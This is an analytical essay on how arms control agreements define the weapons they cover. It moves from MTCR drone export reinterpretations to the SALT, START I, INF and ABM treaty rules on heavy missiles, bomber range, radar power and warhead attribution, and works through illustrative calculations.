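UNMOVIC credits its extra technical limits with preventing Iraq from developing banned missiles while inspectors were in the country. The timing fits, since Iraq kept within the diameter limit until 1998 and exceeded it soon afterwards. But UNMOVIC was assessing a system that it and its predecessor had run, and the diameter rule never operated alone. Inspectors also watched flight tests, installed cameras, searched documents, tagged missile parts and monitored imports. Monitoring imports may have mattered as much as any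 other measure, because Iraq could not make liquid-propellant engines itself. For the Al Samoud 2 programme, it imported about 380 SA-2 engines outside the official channel and took more from around 180 of its own anti-aircraft missiles. The Iraqi case is good evidence that inspectors can enforce a limit on range, which is not visible on the missile itself, by checking dimensions and parts, but it is much weaker evidence of how a diameter limit would work without inspectors.

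### Large drones and a definition written for nuclear delivery

Large surveillance drones have the opposite problem. They can fly far more than 300 kilometres, so payload alone decides whether they fall into Category I. A surveillance drone is better if it can carry a heavy load of sensors and fuel, but under the annex that capacity also makes it a potential carrier for a crude nuclear weapon. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules* identifies the American aircraft at issue as General Atomics' Predator and Reaper and Northrop Grumman's Global Hawk.

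Christopher Ford, the American assistant secretary of state responsible for non-proliferation, argued for treating such aircraft differently in *The New U.S. Policy on UAS Exports* (2020), because many drones met the definition but posed none of the nuclear threat that the regime was set up to address. (UAS, or unmanned aerial systems, is the official term for drones.) The presumption of denial kept members out of a growing market, while countries outside the regime, such as China, could sell to anyone. In his view this also harmed non-proliferation, because the sales went to the exporters least careful about their customers. Ford's argument is plausible, but he was defending his own government's policy and gave no figures for how many sales had gone elsewhere.

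In March 2018 the United States proposed that members treat some Category I drones as Category II. The proposal covered drones with a maximum speed below 800 kilometres an hour, and buyers had to give assurances about their use, including that the drones would not deliver weapons of mass destruction. American officials pressed the idea for more than two years, including at five meetings of technical experts and two full plenaries, and revised it several times. The regime works by consensus, and some members would not agree. Ford did not name them, but he complained that a single "bellicose geopolitical revisionist", probably Russia, could block a sensible reform.

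The United States then adopted much the same rule on its own. On 24 July 2020 it announced that the presumption of denial "will be overcome" for a subset of drones slower than 800 kilometres an hour. It kept the presumption for cruise missiles, hypersonic vehicles and advanced combat drones, and still refused exports of production facilities. Slower drones still needed case-by-case approval, and a buyer could not arm an unarmed drone without American permission.

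Speed had some logic as a test, because a slow drone lacks the speed and surprise that set missiles apart from crewed bombers when the regime began. But the limit of 800 kilometres an hour is well above the typical speeds of large drones. Cruise missiles could also fall below it, so the policy had to exclude them by name.

Ford also argued more generally that rules based on "fixed technological parameters" go out of date quickly where technology moves fast. He pointed to American efforts to set norms for cyberspace that define irresponsible behaviour by its effects rather than by the tools involved. The drone policy did not follow that example. It corrected one fixed parameter by adding another, a speed limit, which will also go out of date if ordinary surveillance drones become faster.

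### From slow drones to "fighter aircraft"

The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* records that the Commerce Department wrote the new policy into its licensing rules in January 2021 and that the Biden administration kept it. According to the Washington Institute, Biden's officials announced a more permissive interpretation in January 2025.

On 15 September 2025 the State Department announced that it would review requests for certain advanced drones much as it reviews requests for crewed fighters. *US reinterprets arms control pact to ease military drone exports* (Gordon, 2025) gives the F-16 as an example of such a fighter. Officials still consider each sale individually, under the general American policy on conventional arms transfers. The 2020 policy had kept drones inside the missile regime and used a number to relax their treatment.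 The 2025 policy depends on the analogy that a large drone is more like an aircraft than a missile, which moves drones across the boundary the regime's founders drew between missiles and crewed aircraft.

The State Department gave commercial as well as technical reasons for the change. It expected faster decisions and new markets for American manufacturers, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Shift in Drone Export Policy to Open New Markets, State Department Says* (2025). Arms Control Today's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* cites a Reuters report that the change would allow the sale of more than 100 MQ-9 Reaper drones to Saudi Arabia.

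The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation reports that critics of the 2020 decision feared it would weaken the regime by offering more ways around its purpose. The larger worry is that each member could decide for itself what the line covers. Nobody enforces the line, so it constrains exporters mainly because they all interpret it in roughly the same way. Once one member has exempted a class of product that its own companies sell, others can do the same for theirs, and they might exempt something more dangerous than a slow drone.

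Ford answered that the guidelines set a presumption, not a prohibition, that a government can always rebut it, and that each government makes its own decision. He is right about the text, but the same guidelines reserve Category I approvals for rare occasions, and a standing policy for a whole class of aircraft is hard to describe as rare. Ford himself wrote that it would have been "far better for the regime" if the members had adopted the change together.

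The case for treating slow surveillance drones differently from missiles seems sound if the only concern is nuclear delivery. The way the United States did it is harder to defend, though under the consensus rule it had to either accept a definition from 1987 or act alone. The annex's threshold has not changed, but the largest American exporters now face a different rule for large drones from the one their government agreed with its partners.

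## Weight, range and speed limits in the US-Soviet treaties

American and Soviet negotiators often used terms such as "heavy" before agreeing on numbers to define them. SALT I restricted "heavy" missiles without defining the term, and SALT II left open which future bombers would count as heavy. By START I, the two sides had replaced most of these terms with measurements. For each measurement, they had to choose between a weapon's capability, which the MTCR uses, and its performance in tests. Test results are easier to agree on, but they are further from what the other side fears.

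### Heavy missiles

SALT I barred each side from converting launchers for light ICBMs, or for ICBMs of types deployed before 1964, into launchers for modern heavy ICBMs. The United States wanted this rule because of the SS-9, the largest Soviet missile of the time. A bigger missile can carry more or larger warheads, which makes it more dangerous to the other side's silos.

The Soviet delegation would not agree on a definition of a heavy missile. On the day of signing, the American delegation said it would treat as heavy any ICBM with a volume "significantly greater" than that of the largest light ICBM then in service. The Aerospace Corporation text lists this among the unilateral statements, which did not bind the other side.

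The Soviet Union then began replacing one of its light missiles, the SS-11, with the SS-19. The Heritage Foundation's *Examining SALT Violations and the Problems of Verification* (1978), a critique from a conservative think tank, gives the SS-11 a volume of 69 cubic metres and the SS-19 about 100, some 45 percent more. The SS-19 was plainly heavy under the American statement. But the State Department concluded in 1978 that its size was "not a violation", because the Soviet delegation had said throughout the talks that it did not accept the American definition. That reading seems right, although the new missile defeated much of what the United States had wanted from the rule.

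The only agreed limit on size was the 10 to 15 percent allowed for growth in silo dimensions. Even this was ambiguous, because a silo has two dimensions and its volume depends on both:

volume ratio = (diameter ratio)² × depth ratio

Making a silo 15 percent deeper increases its volume by 15 percent. Making it 15 percent wider increases its volume by 32 percent, and doing both increases it by 52 percent. Paul Nitze, one of the American negotiators, told Congress that the limit applied to one dimension or some combination of the two, and did not allow 15 percent in each. SALT II settled the question by limiting the increase in internal volume to 32 percent, the figure for a 15 percent increase in diameter alone, and letting each side choose which dimension to enlarge. The increase was measured from the silo's size in May 1972, or when it became operational if that was later, so neither side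 could add 32 percent repeatedly.

Silo size was still a loose proxy for missile size, because engineers could fit a larger missile into the same silo. In a "cold launch", compressed gas pushes the missile out of the silo. The defence analyst Colin Gray, quoted by the Heritage Foundation, estimated that this could increase the usable diameter by up to half. The SS-19 did not need the technique, and American intelligence found no sign that its silos had grown beyond the limit.

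Each government also had to be able to see the other's silos. In early 1977 American analysts noticed a large net over a Soviet test silo under conversion, and the United States complained that the net could hide an increase in the silo's dimensions. The Soviet Union denied that the agreement applied but removed the net, according to the State Department report in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Briefing on SALT I Compliance* (1979). The Soviet Union similarly complained about the shelters that American crews put over Minuteman silos during construction work. The United States said the shelters only protected against the weather, but it reduced their size by almost half and stopped using them in 1979.

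### From a benchmark missile to kilograms

SALT II finally defined a heavy ICBM as one whose launch-weight or throw-weight exceeded that of the heaviest light ICBM either side had deployed when they signed the treaty. An agreed understanding in the American Presidency Project text identifies that missile as the SS-19. The United States had therefore accepted as light the missile it had objected to, in return for a rule that would stop later light missiles from being heavier. The treaty also set an upper limit for heavy missiles based on the Soviet SS-18, the heaviest then deployed.

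The benchmark had two advantages over the American statement of 1972. Both sides had agreed to it, and it measured weight, which is more closely related than volume to what a missile can deliver. But the definition did not give the weight in kilograms. The Soviet Union knew what the SS-19 weighed, while the United States had to estimate it, so the two governments could have applied the same definition with different numbers.

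START I defined a heavy ICBM as one of a type "any one of which" has a launch-weight above 106,000 kilograms or a throw-weight above 4,350 kilograms. According to the American government's commentary in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, both figures came from the values declared for the SS-19. Because a heavy missile had to exceed one of them, the SS-19 remained light. Under the "any one of which" wording, a single missile above either figure would make its whole type heavy. The negotiators used the same figures for submarine-launched missiles.

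START I defined launch-weight as the greatest weight of a fully loaded missile at first-stage ignition "demonstrated during flight tests" of that type. This avoids arguments about how much heavier a missile could be, but it can miss a state that tests a missile with a light load and deploys it with a heavier one, although that state would be relying on a configuration it had never flown. To make test results harder to hide, START I also banned, with limited exceptions, encrypting telemetry, jamming it, or recording it on board for later recovery instead of broadcasting it.

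### Where the rocket ends and the payload begins

Throw-weight is harder to define than launch-weight because the bus, which is part of the payload, has its own engines for manoeuvring. A country could therefore describe the bus as a small rocket stage and exclude it from the throw-weight.

The negotiators distinguished a missile's stages from the devices that release or aim its reentry vehicles partly by how much speed each could add. In SALT II, a device that released several reentry vehicles, or aimed a single one, counted towards throw-weight if it could add no more than 1,000 metres per second to their velocity. START I defined a stage as a section of the missile whose engine can add more than 1,000 metres per second to the velocity of its payload.

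Some missiles don't fit either description because their last stage releases the reentry vehicles itself, without a separate bus. START I had a separate method for calculating their throw-weight. American negotiators believed that the Soviet SS-N-23 submarine missile belonged in this group, but late in the talks the Soviet side insisted that it had a separate bus. The United States did not change its view, but in a formal statement on 29 July 1991 it accepted the throw-weight that the Soviet Union had declared and reserved the right to contest the figure for any new or modified missile of similar design. The exact definition did not prevent a dispute, because the two sides disagreed about how the missile worked.

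### The Backfire bomber

SALT II counted a future bomber as heavy if it could do the job of existing heavy bombers at least as well as they could, but it did not explain how to judge this. The parties were to agree on criteria in the Standing Consultative Commission, a joint body that dealt with questions about the agreements, and then decide case by case.

The Soviet Tu-22M bomber, which NATO called the Backfire, was difficult to classify and to deal with in the treaty. The Soviet Union described it as medium-range, while the United States worried that it could be made to reach American territory, for example by refuelling in flight. An American negotiating paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library outlined a deal that would have left the Backfire unlimited for the time being and deleted the reference to it from the draft.

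The final treaty did not list the Backfire as a heavy bomber. Two days before the signing, Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev gave President Carter a written statement that the Soviet Union would not give the aircraft the ability to strike the United States, whether by increasing its radius of action or by other means, including in-flight refuelling. The statement also ruled out raising the production rate, which Brezhnev confirmed would not exceed 30 a year. Carter replied that the United States was entering into SALT II on the basis of these commitments and considered them essential to the treaty's obligations.

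The statement combined a promise about capability with a clear limit on production, but that limit allowed a large force. At 30 aircraft a year, the Soviet Union could have built about 195 Backfires between the signing and the treaty's planned expiry at the end of 1985, compared with the 156 heavy bombers it declared in 1979. Much therefore depended on the promise about range, which was harder to check. An aircraft's radius of action depends on its load and flight path, and a crew could learn to refuel in flight without any obvious change to the aircraft.

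### START I's test for heavy bombers

START I replaced the mission test for future bombers with two criteria. A bomber counted as heavy if its range exceeded 8,000 kilometres or if it was equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles. As with missiles, if one aircraft met either criterion, its whole type would count as heavy.

The definition of range dealt with many of the problems that had made the Backfire difficult. Range meant the farthest an aircraft of that type could fly without refuelling, with full internal and external tanks and 7,500 kilograms of weapons, on the flight profile that used the least fuel per kilometre. No more than 5 percent of the fuel could remain after landing. This definition measures capability, because it depends on how far the aircraft can fly, whether or not anyone has flown it that far.

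An invented example shows why the load and the fuel reserve had to be fixed. Suppose that a bomber weighs 55,000 kilograms empty and carries 50,000 kilograms of fuel. Engineers can estimate the range of a jet in steady cruise with a simple equation:

range = cruise factor × ln(take-off weight ÷ landing weight)

The cruise factor combines the aircraft's speed, aerodynamic efficiency and engine fuel consumption. For this bomber it is 13,000 kilometres. The calculation leaves out climb and descent, which the treaty included.

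| Weapons load | Fuel left after landing | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 kg | None | 8,134 km |
| 7,500 kg | None | 7,641 km |
| 7,500 kg | 5 percent | 7,131 km |
| 7,500 kg | 20 percent | 5,712 km |

This bomber would exceed the 8,000-kilometre threshold with a light load. With the treaty's standard load it falls below the threshold, whether it lands with empty tanks or with the 5 percent fuel reserve that the rule allows. Without the limit on reserve fuel, the owner of a bomber that exceeded the threshold could have stated a range far below 8,000 kilometres by assuming a large reserve.

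A standard test ignores other ways of using the aircraft. The bomber in the example could still fly more than 8,000 kilometres with a small load, or much farther if a tanker refuelled it. The parties to START I accepted this limitation in exchange for a number that two teams of engineers could calculate in the same way.

### The 310-square-metre rule

An outside analyst would still have had to estimate the fuel consumption and aerodynamics of an unfamiliar bomber. START I therefore added a test that a satellite photograph could help to settle. If a new type of bomber had a planform area above 310 square metres, it counted as heavy unless its owner could show otherwise. (The treaty did not define planform area, but the American commentary takes it to mean the area of the whole aircraft as seen from directly above.)

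The owner had to give the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission, which succeeded the earlier consultative body under START I, information showing that the aircraft met neither heavy-bomber criterion. If the other party was not satisfied, it could continue to treat the bomber as heavy. The Federation of American Scientists stresses in its commentary that the burden of proof was on the owner.

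The area rule suits the problem well because it puts the burden of proof on the owner, which has the design data that the other side lacks. Under an ordinary range limit, the suspicious party has to prove that an aircraft can fly too far, so the owner benefits from keeping its performance secret. If the owner withholds that information under the area rule, a large bomber counts against its limits. The other party could still refuse to be satisfied for political reasons, and the definition sets no standard for how much evidence is enough.

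The area threshold also did not have to measure range accurately, because a large bomber with short range could escape the heavy category once its owner produced the data, and a small one with a range above 8,000 kilometres counted as heavy anyway. The negotiators chose 310 square metres to cover new bombers of roughly the Backfire's size. The rule was meant for new types, so it did not settle the old argument about the Backfire itself.

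START I used the same two thresholds to stop states from turning other aircraft into bombers. It prohibited nuclear weapons on any airplane not originally built as a bomber if its range was 8,000 kilometres or more, or its planform area was over 310 square metres. An unarmed airliner or transport could exceed these thresholds without counting as a heavy bomber.

The treaty also made an exception for bombers equipped only for operations at sea. The United States wanted to be able to replace its P-3 Orion patrol aircraft without the successor counting as a heavy bomber. To qualify, an aircraft could not carry long-range nuclear cruise missiles or be a version of a bomber the treaty already counted.

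### How far a missile can fly

The range definitions in START I, which the Federation of American Scientists also reproduces, differ between kinds of weapon.

| Weapon | What counted as its range | Standard load |
|---|---|---|
| Air-launched cruise missile | The farthest it can fly in its standard design mode until it runs out of fuel | None given |
| Ballistic missile | The greatest distance measured from launch to the impact of a reentry vehicle | None given |
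| Aircraft | The farthest it can fly without refuelling, on the most economical profile | 7,500 kg |

The definitions for cruise missiles and aircraft concern what the weapon can do, while the ballistic missile definition is tied more closely to actual flights because it refers to a measured distance between a launch point and an impact point. The INF Treaty drew the same distinction more explicitly. It defined a new ballistic missile's range as the greatest distance it had flown in tests, and a new cruise missile's range as the distance it could fly before running out of fuel.

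The reason is probably what each side could observe. Radars can follow a ballistic missile on a long test, and its reentry vehicle comes down at a definite place. A cruise missile can fly low, turn repeatedly over a test range and land with fuel still in its tank, so the length of one flight is weaker evidence of how far it could go.

SALT II used both capability and test results to apply a 600-kilometre range threshold to cruise missiles. It defined range by capability, but a missile that had flown more than 600 kilometres in a test automatically counted as capable of doing so. Shorter tests did not prove that a missile was below the threshold, so analysts had to judge the hard cases by estimating the fuel supply and engine efficiency of a missile they might never have examined.

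Ballistic missiles fell under different treaties depending on whether their range exceeded 5,500 kilometres. The INF Treaty banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, and START I used the upper figure so that its definition of an ICBM would begin where the ban ended. Missiles with longer ranges were therefore limited in number instead of banned. If range is judged by flight tests, a state could fly a missile slightly farther than 5,500 kilometres with a light load, declare it an ICBM, and then deploy it with a heavier load against the closer targets that the INF Treaty was meant to protect.

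### The SS-20 and untested range

The opposite danger, a missile with more range than its tests had shown, had come up in the 1970s. SALT I did not count the Soviet SS-20 because it was a mobile missile of intermediate range. But the Heritage Foundation pointed out that the SS-20 used the first two stages of an ICBM, the SS-16, and might reach intercontinental range with a lighter payload or an extra stage. It also reported that American analysts, after decoding the telemetry, believed the SS-20 had flown with about 2,000 pounds of ballast. With fuel in place of the ballast, the missile could fly much farther.

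In its 1979 report to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, the State Department estimated more cautiously that the SS-20 could reach the Aleutian Islands and western Alaska from its likely bases in the eastern Soviet Union, but not the 48 contiguous states. This estimate was for the missile as deployed, while the critics were concerned with what it could be converted into.

SALT II addressed the possible conversion of the SS-20 into an ICBM by restricting hardware. The Soviet Union agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to produce its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. If the treaty had banned only the complete SS-16, the Soviet Union could still have made the third stage, which might have turned an SS-20 into a very similar missile. Each side also agreed not to convert launchers of shorter-range ballistic missiles into ICBM launchers,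 or to test them for that purpose.

The ban on parts made the most obvious conversion harder, and it meant the two governments did not have to agree on the SS-20's maximum range. The Soviet Union could still fly the SS-20 with a lighter payload, or with fuel in place of ballast, and the ban on production was hard to monitor.

### Separating missile defence from air defence

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which the two sides signed alongside SALT I, limited defences against strategic missiles. The two sides again had to choose whether to define the systems it covered by their capability or by how they had been tested. Both had radars and anti-aircraft missiles for other purposes, and either might make them good enough for missile defence.

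The negotiators agreed not to deploy phased-array radars, which steer their beams electronically, with a "potential" above three million, except in permitted defences. A radar's potential is the average power it emits, in watts, multiplied by the area of its antenna, in square metres. A radar that emitted 10,000 watts through an antenna of 300 square metres would be exactly at the limit. The negotiators exempted radars that track objects in space or serve as national technical means, and the treaty separately allowed early-warning radars on the edge of each country, facing outwards.

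These exemptions made a radar's purpose as important as its power. In October 1978 the Soviet Union complained that the new American PAVE PAWS radars, together with other large radars, could support a defence of the whole country. The United States replied that the radars were for early warning and, secondarily, for tracking objects in space, and supplied supporting technical information. The power threshold could not settle the dispute, which was about what the radars were for.

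The ABM Treaty barred both sides from giving anti-aircraft missiles the ability to counter strategic ballistic missiles and from testing them "in an ABM mode". The American delegation said in April 1972 that it would apply the phrase to an interceptor tested against a target whose flight path had the characteristics of a strategic missile's, but it gave no speed or range for such a target. The State Department reported in 1979 that it had not seen the Soviet SA-5, the anti-aircraft missile critics mentioned most often, tested in this way.

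The lack of a numerical limit mattered more for defences against shorter-range "theatre" ballistic missiles than for defences against aircraft, because the faster theatre missiles begin to resemble strategic ones. In 1997 American and Russian negotiators agreed to distinguish theatre defences from strategic ones by the speed of the interceptor and the speed and range of its test targets, but those agreements never took effect.

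## Attributing warheads to missile types and bombers

Limits on weight, range and speed determined which weapons a treaty covered. Negotiators determined how much each weapon added to a total by attribution, which assigns the same figure to every missile of a type. SALT II used a simple version to determine whether a missile counted as MIRVed, and START I extended it to the number of warheads.

### SALT II's rule for MIRVed types

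SALT II set three limits on MIRVed forces within its overall ceiling. Each side could have up to 820 launchers for MIRVed ICBMs and up to 1,200 in total for MIRVed ballistic missiles of every kind. The widest limit, 1,320, also included heavy bombers equipped for long-range cruise missiles. To check any of these limits, an analyst had to know which silos held MIRVed missiles, and satellites could not show that.

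The negotiators relied on flight tests instead. Under the agreed statements in The American Presidency Project text, a missile type counted as MIRVed once its owner had tested it with two or more independently targetable reentry vehicles, even if the owner had also tested it with one. This mattered most for the Soviet Union, which had tested all four of its listed MIRVed types in both configurations. Because a single-warhead SS-18 counted toward the 820 limit just as a ten-warhead one did, the Soviet Union could not exempt some of its SS-18s by claiming that they carried only one warhead.

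Under a matching rule, a launcher that had contained or fired a MIRVed missile counted as a MIRV launcher, and so did every other launcher of its type, except those used only for tests and training. One observed launch could therefore make a hundred silos count as MIRV launchers, and the owner could not remove a silo from the count by putting a different missile in it.

These rules established whether a missile counted as MIRVed, but not how many warheads it carried. SALT II capped that number separately for each type of missile. Neither side could test or deploy an existing ICBM type with more reentry vehicles than that type had flown with by 1 May 1979. Each side's one permitted new ICBM type could carry at most ten, and submarine missiles at most fourteen. The treaty did not limit the total number of warheads.

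### Derazhnya and Pervomaysk

The launcher rule works only if observers can tell launcher types apart. American officials said they could not be certain which silos held MIRVed missiles and which held single-warhead ones at two Soviet missile fields, near Derazhnya and Pervomaysk in what is now Ukraine. In September 1977 President Carter proposed counting all of them as MIRVed.

According to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*, the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, replied that the problem was "artificially contrived", because MIRV launchers had distinctive features that American satellites could see. He still accepted the proposal, but linked this concession to Carter's assurance that there would be no separate limit on putting MIRVs on heavy missiles, and said that the decision had been painful for his government. The 1979 treaty counts every ICBM launcher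 in the two areas towards the MIRV limits.

The Soviet Union accepted an overcount. If, hypothetically, 50 of the silos held single-warhead missiles, the Soviet Union could deploy at most 770 MIRVed ICBMs, while the United States could deploy 820. The counting rule protected the United States against an undercount. If the United States had accepted a Soviet assurance that those 50 silos held single-warhead missiles, but each actually held a missile with six warheads, it would have undercounted Soviet warheads by 250.

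The ambiguity counted against the side that had built the silos, so both sides had a reason to make future launchers easier to tell apart. SALT II also required them to do so. Launchers built or converted after the treaty took effect had to show from the outside whether they were for MIRVed missiles, and so did submarines. Work already under way was exempt.

At the same meeting, Carter raised a weakness in any rule based on tests. A state could test a new missile and, once the tests were over, fit it with MIRVs that it had already tested on another missile. The new type would never have flown with several warheads, so SALT II's rule would not count it as MIRVed. Carter proposed ending all tests of new ICBMs. Gromyko, who had understood that American sensors could tell MIRVed missiles from others during tests, asked since when the United States was "a technically underdeveloped country". But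 better sensors would not have helped, because the state would fit the MIRVs after the last test. SALT II reduced the danger by allowing each side only one new type of ICBM. START I allowed more new types, so it needed a different solution.

### Counting warheads instead of launchers

In 1982 the Reagan administration proposed cutting each side's ballistic missile warheads from about 7,500 to 5,000, with no more than 2,500 of them on ICBMs. The Congressional Research Service (1982) pointed out that such a limit required an agreed method for counting warheads.

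START I, signed nine years later, made the warhead a unit of account. The American government's commentary, in the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, explains that a "warhead" under the treaty's limits "is not a physical object". The treaty calls the object on the missile a reentry vehicle. For each type of missile, the calculation was:

attributed warheads = deployed launchers × warheads attributed to that type

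Every deployed launcher also counted as holding a missile, even if it was empty. A new silo counted as full once its builders had finished pouring the concrete, or 12 months after they began digging, whichever came first. Neither side could therefore lower its total by saying that some of its silos were empty.

The treaty applied a similar rule to launch canisters, the sealed tubes in which the Soviet Union kept nearly all its ICBMs. A canister counted as holding a missile from the time it left the plant where it was loaded until the missile was fired or removed for elimination. Canisters holding training models were exempt, but the commentary acknowledges that satellites cannot distinguish them from canisters holding real missiles. If one turned up at an undeclared site, its owner would have to show that it held no missile, perhaps by offering a visit.

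The parties listed the number of warheads attributed to each existing missile type in a memorandum attached to the treaty. They had agreed on nearly all of these numbers at the Washington summit in December 1987. The Soviet Union's 308 SS-18s, at ten warheads each, accounted for 3,080 of the 10,271 warheads attributed to it in September 1990.

The attributed number was also a ceiling, because neither side could test or deploy a missile with more reentry vehicles than the treaty attributed to it. A state could load fewer, but its counted total stayed the same unless it used a limited right to lower the attributed number formally. Attribution could work without constant inspection partly because secretly removing warheads freed no room under the limit, and a state that secretly added them would usually have to rely on a load it had never flight-tested. The lack of testing was less of an obstacle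 for the Minuteman III, which had flown with more reentry vehicles than it reportedly carried in service.

START I made an exception for the Soviet SS-11. Some SS-11s carried three reentry vehicles that could not be aimed at separate targets, and the treaty counted each of these missiles as carrying one warhead. The Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* notes that no other existing missile on either side had such a payload. If either side had built a new missile with one, each of its reentry vehicles would have counted as a warhead.

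### Flight tests that release nothing

The parties could not agree in advance on warhead numbers for missiles that nobody had designed yet. START I therefore attributed to each new type the largest number of reentry vehicles it had carried in a flight test. This gave each party a reason to test new missiles with fewer reentry vehicles than they could carry.

An owner could do so and still rehearse the full load. The bus could manoeuvre as if to release ten reentry vehicles but release only three, and its engineers would still learn much of what they needed to know about a ten-warhead payload. START I closed this gap by counting the empty manoeuvres too:

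tested number = reentry vehicles released + dispensing procedures that released none

The flight just described would count as a test with ten reentry vehicles. Decoy releases did not count if the bus used a different procedure for them than for reentry vehicles. If it released both in the same way, the decoys would raise the number of warheads attributed to the missile. The other side could look for the release manoeuvres in the missile's telemetry.

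The two governments also had to settle whose tests counted. The United States had agreed to sell its Trident II submarine missile to Britain, which could test it with any load. American negotiators told the Soviet side that British tests would not affect the number of warheads attributed to American Trident IIs, but that any missile launched from American soil would count as American. The Soviet chief negotiator said he was satisfied. The arrangement left a small gap, because American ranges helped track British tests and the United States could in principle have learned from those tests how its own missile behaved with a different load.

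### The 40 percent rule

A state could avoid the rule on empty manoeuvres by not rehearsing at all. It might test a new missile with two reentry vehicles, using a bus that had already proved itself on another missile, and count on adding more later. This is close to the case that Carter had described. START I dealt with it by setting a minimum based on weight:

minimum = largest whole number below (0.40 × throw-weight ÷ weight of the lightest reentry vehicle tested on that type)

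The missile was then attributed with this minimum or with the number tested, whichever was greater.

A hypothetical missile has a throw-weight of 1,200 kilograms, and its lightest tested reentry vehicle weighs 110 kilograms. Forty percent of the throw-weight is 480 kilograms, and 480 divided by 110 is 4.36, so the treaty attributes at least four warheads to the missile. It counts as four even if the owner has tested it with only two reentry vehicles, but as six if the owner has tested it with six.

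The minimum depends heavily on the weight of the reentry vehicle. For the same missile:

| Lightest reentry vehicle tested | 480 kg ÷ that weight | Minimum attributed |
|---|---|---|
| 110 kg | 4.36 | 4 |
| 150 kg | 3.20 | 3 |
| 200 kg | 2.40 | 2 |
| 300 kg | 1.60 | 1 |

The treaty specifies the nearest integer "smaller than" the result. Under a literal reading, a reentry vehicle of 120 kilograms gives a minimum of three, because 480 divided by 120 is exactly four.

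The rule also covered new missiles with one reentry vehicle. If this missile carried a single 300-kilogram reentry vehicle, it would count as one warhead. With a 150-kilogram one, it would count as three, even though it had never flown with more than one. In general, a new single-warhead missile could count as one only if its reentry vehicle made up about a fifth or more of the throw-weight, so unused throw-weight could raise a missile's count.

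An owner could lower the minimum by testing only heavy reentry vehicles, but it would then have to deploy those vehicles or trust lighter ones it had never flown on that missile. It also could not choose a convenient throw-weight, because a separate protocol set out how to determine the figure, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Throw-Weight Protocol* explains.

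The figure of 40 percent was a compromise. According to the commentary, reentry vehicles make up roughly half the throw-weight of a modern missile, and fuel, guidance and the dispensing mechanism make up most of the rest. Some Soviet designs were less efficient, so the Soviet Union insisted on 40 percent to avoid counting warheads that its missiles could not carry. If reentry vehicles made up 50 percent of its throw-weight, the missile in the example could carry five of 110 kilograms each, but its owner could test it with four and have it count as four. Deploying a fifth would break the treaty, but the owner could add one if the treaty ended.

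The 40 percent rule did not apply to existing types, whose warhead numbers the parties had already agreed on. It covered new types that carried one reentry vehicle, or several on a payload section of an existing design. If a new missile had a "fundamentally new" payload section for several reentry vehicles, the parties had to agree in the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission whether the rule applied. Until they did, the missile was counted as carrying the highest number of reentry vehicles with which it had been tested. Each side could have no more than two such types.

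This exemption could have made the rule ineffective if a state had been able to call any new bus fundamentally new. The negotiators did not define the phrase, but they listed designs that did not qualify. These included any design with the essential features of an existing one, any bus that released reentry vehicles one after another towards different aim points, and any missile whose last stage released them. The other side also had to be able to observe the novelty with its national technical means. Nearly every familiar way of delivering several warheads therefore remained subject to the 40 percent rule.

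### Ten, eight or one warhead per bomber

Flight tests are a poor guide to how many weapons a bomber carries. Ground crews can load the same aircraft differently for each mission, and a bomber that releases one cruise missile in a test may have racks for twenty. START I therefore attributed agreed numbers of warheads to bombers, most of them well below what the aircraft could carry.

| Heavy bomber | Warheads attributed to each | Limit on long-range nuclear cruise missiles |
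|---|---|---|
| American, with long-range nuclear cruise missiles, first 150 | 10 | 20 |
| American, with such missiles, beyond 150 | The number it is equipped for | 20 |
| Soviet, with such missiles, first 180 | 8 | 16 |
| Soviet, with such missiles, beyond 180 | The number it is equipped for | 16 |
| Either side's, with other nuclear weapons only | 1 | None allowed |

According to the Federation of American Scientists commentary, the B-52G was equipped for 12 long-range cruise missiles, and B-52Hs were equipped for either 12 or 20. Each of the first 150 bombers counted as ten warheads. Beyond 150, a B-52G would count as 12 and every B-52H as 20, including those equipped for 12, unless the United States declared the two kinds of B-52H as separate variants. Attribution by type thus undercounted the first 150 bombers and could overcount some of the later ones.

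The commentary also calculates how many cruise missiles could go uncounted. The United States could have 150 bombers with 20 missiles each, and ten per bomber would not count, for a total of 1,500 uncounted missiles. The Soviet Union could have 180 bombers with 16 each, and eight per bomber would not count, for a total of 1,440. The two allowances were nearly equal, although the rules behind them looked quite different.

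Those figures leave out bombers armed only with bombs and short-range missiles, each of which counted as one warhead no matter how many it carried. The hypothetical American force below is exactly at the treaty's limit of 6,000 warheads. Its cruise missile loads match those of real B-52s, but the load of 16 bombs is an assumption.

| Part of the force | Warheads attributed | Weapons it could carry |
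|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles, fully loaded | 4,900 | 4,900 |
| 50 bombers with 12 cruise missiles each | 500 | 600 |
| 50 bombers with 20 cruise missiles each | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100 bombers with 16 bombs each | 100 | 1,600 |
| Total | 6,000 | 8,100 |

This force could carry 35 percent more weapons than its official total. Of the 2,100 uncounted weapons, 1,500 are on the bombers that count as one warhead each.

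### Whether the undercounting made sense

The usual argument for counting bombers at a discount is that slow aircraft are poor weapons for a surprise attack. A bomber flying 8,000 kilometres at 850 kilometres an hour takes more than nine hours, while an ICBM takes about half an hour. The country under attack has time to detect the bombers and get its own forces away, and the attacker can still recall the bombers. The Reagan administration's original proposal followed similar reasoning. According to the Congressional Research Service, its main goal was to cut MIRVed ballistic missiles, which were seen as the most destabilising weapons on either side. Under a warhead ceiling, a discount means that weapons on bombers use up less of the limit than weapons on missiles, which encourages each side to rely more on bombers.

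The argument is strongest for bombers that carry bombs, because they have to fly over or near their targets and through any air defences in the way. It is weaker for cruise missiles, which a bomber can release from far outside those defences and which fly too low for radar to detect easily. START I's discount was much steeper for bombs than for cruise missiles, as this reasoning would suggest. But speed matters much less in retaliation, because a city hit ten hours into a war is still destroyed. The discount therefore makes sense only if the ceiling is mainly meant to limit the ability to strike first.

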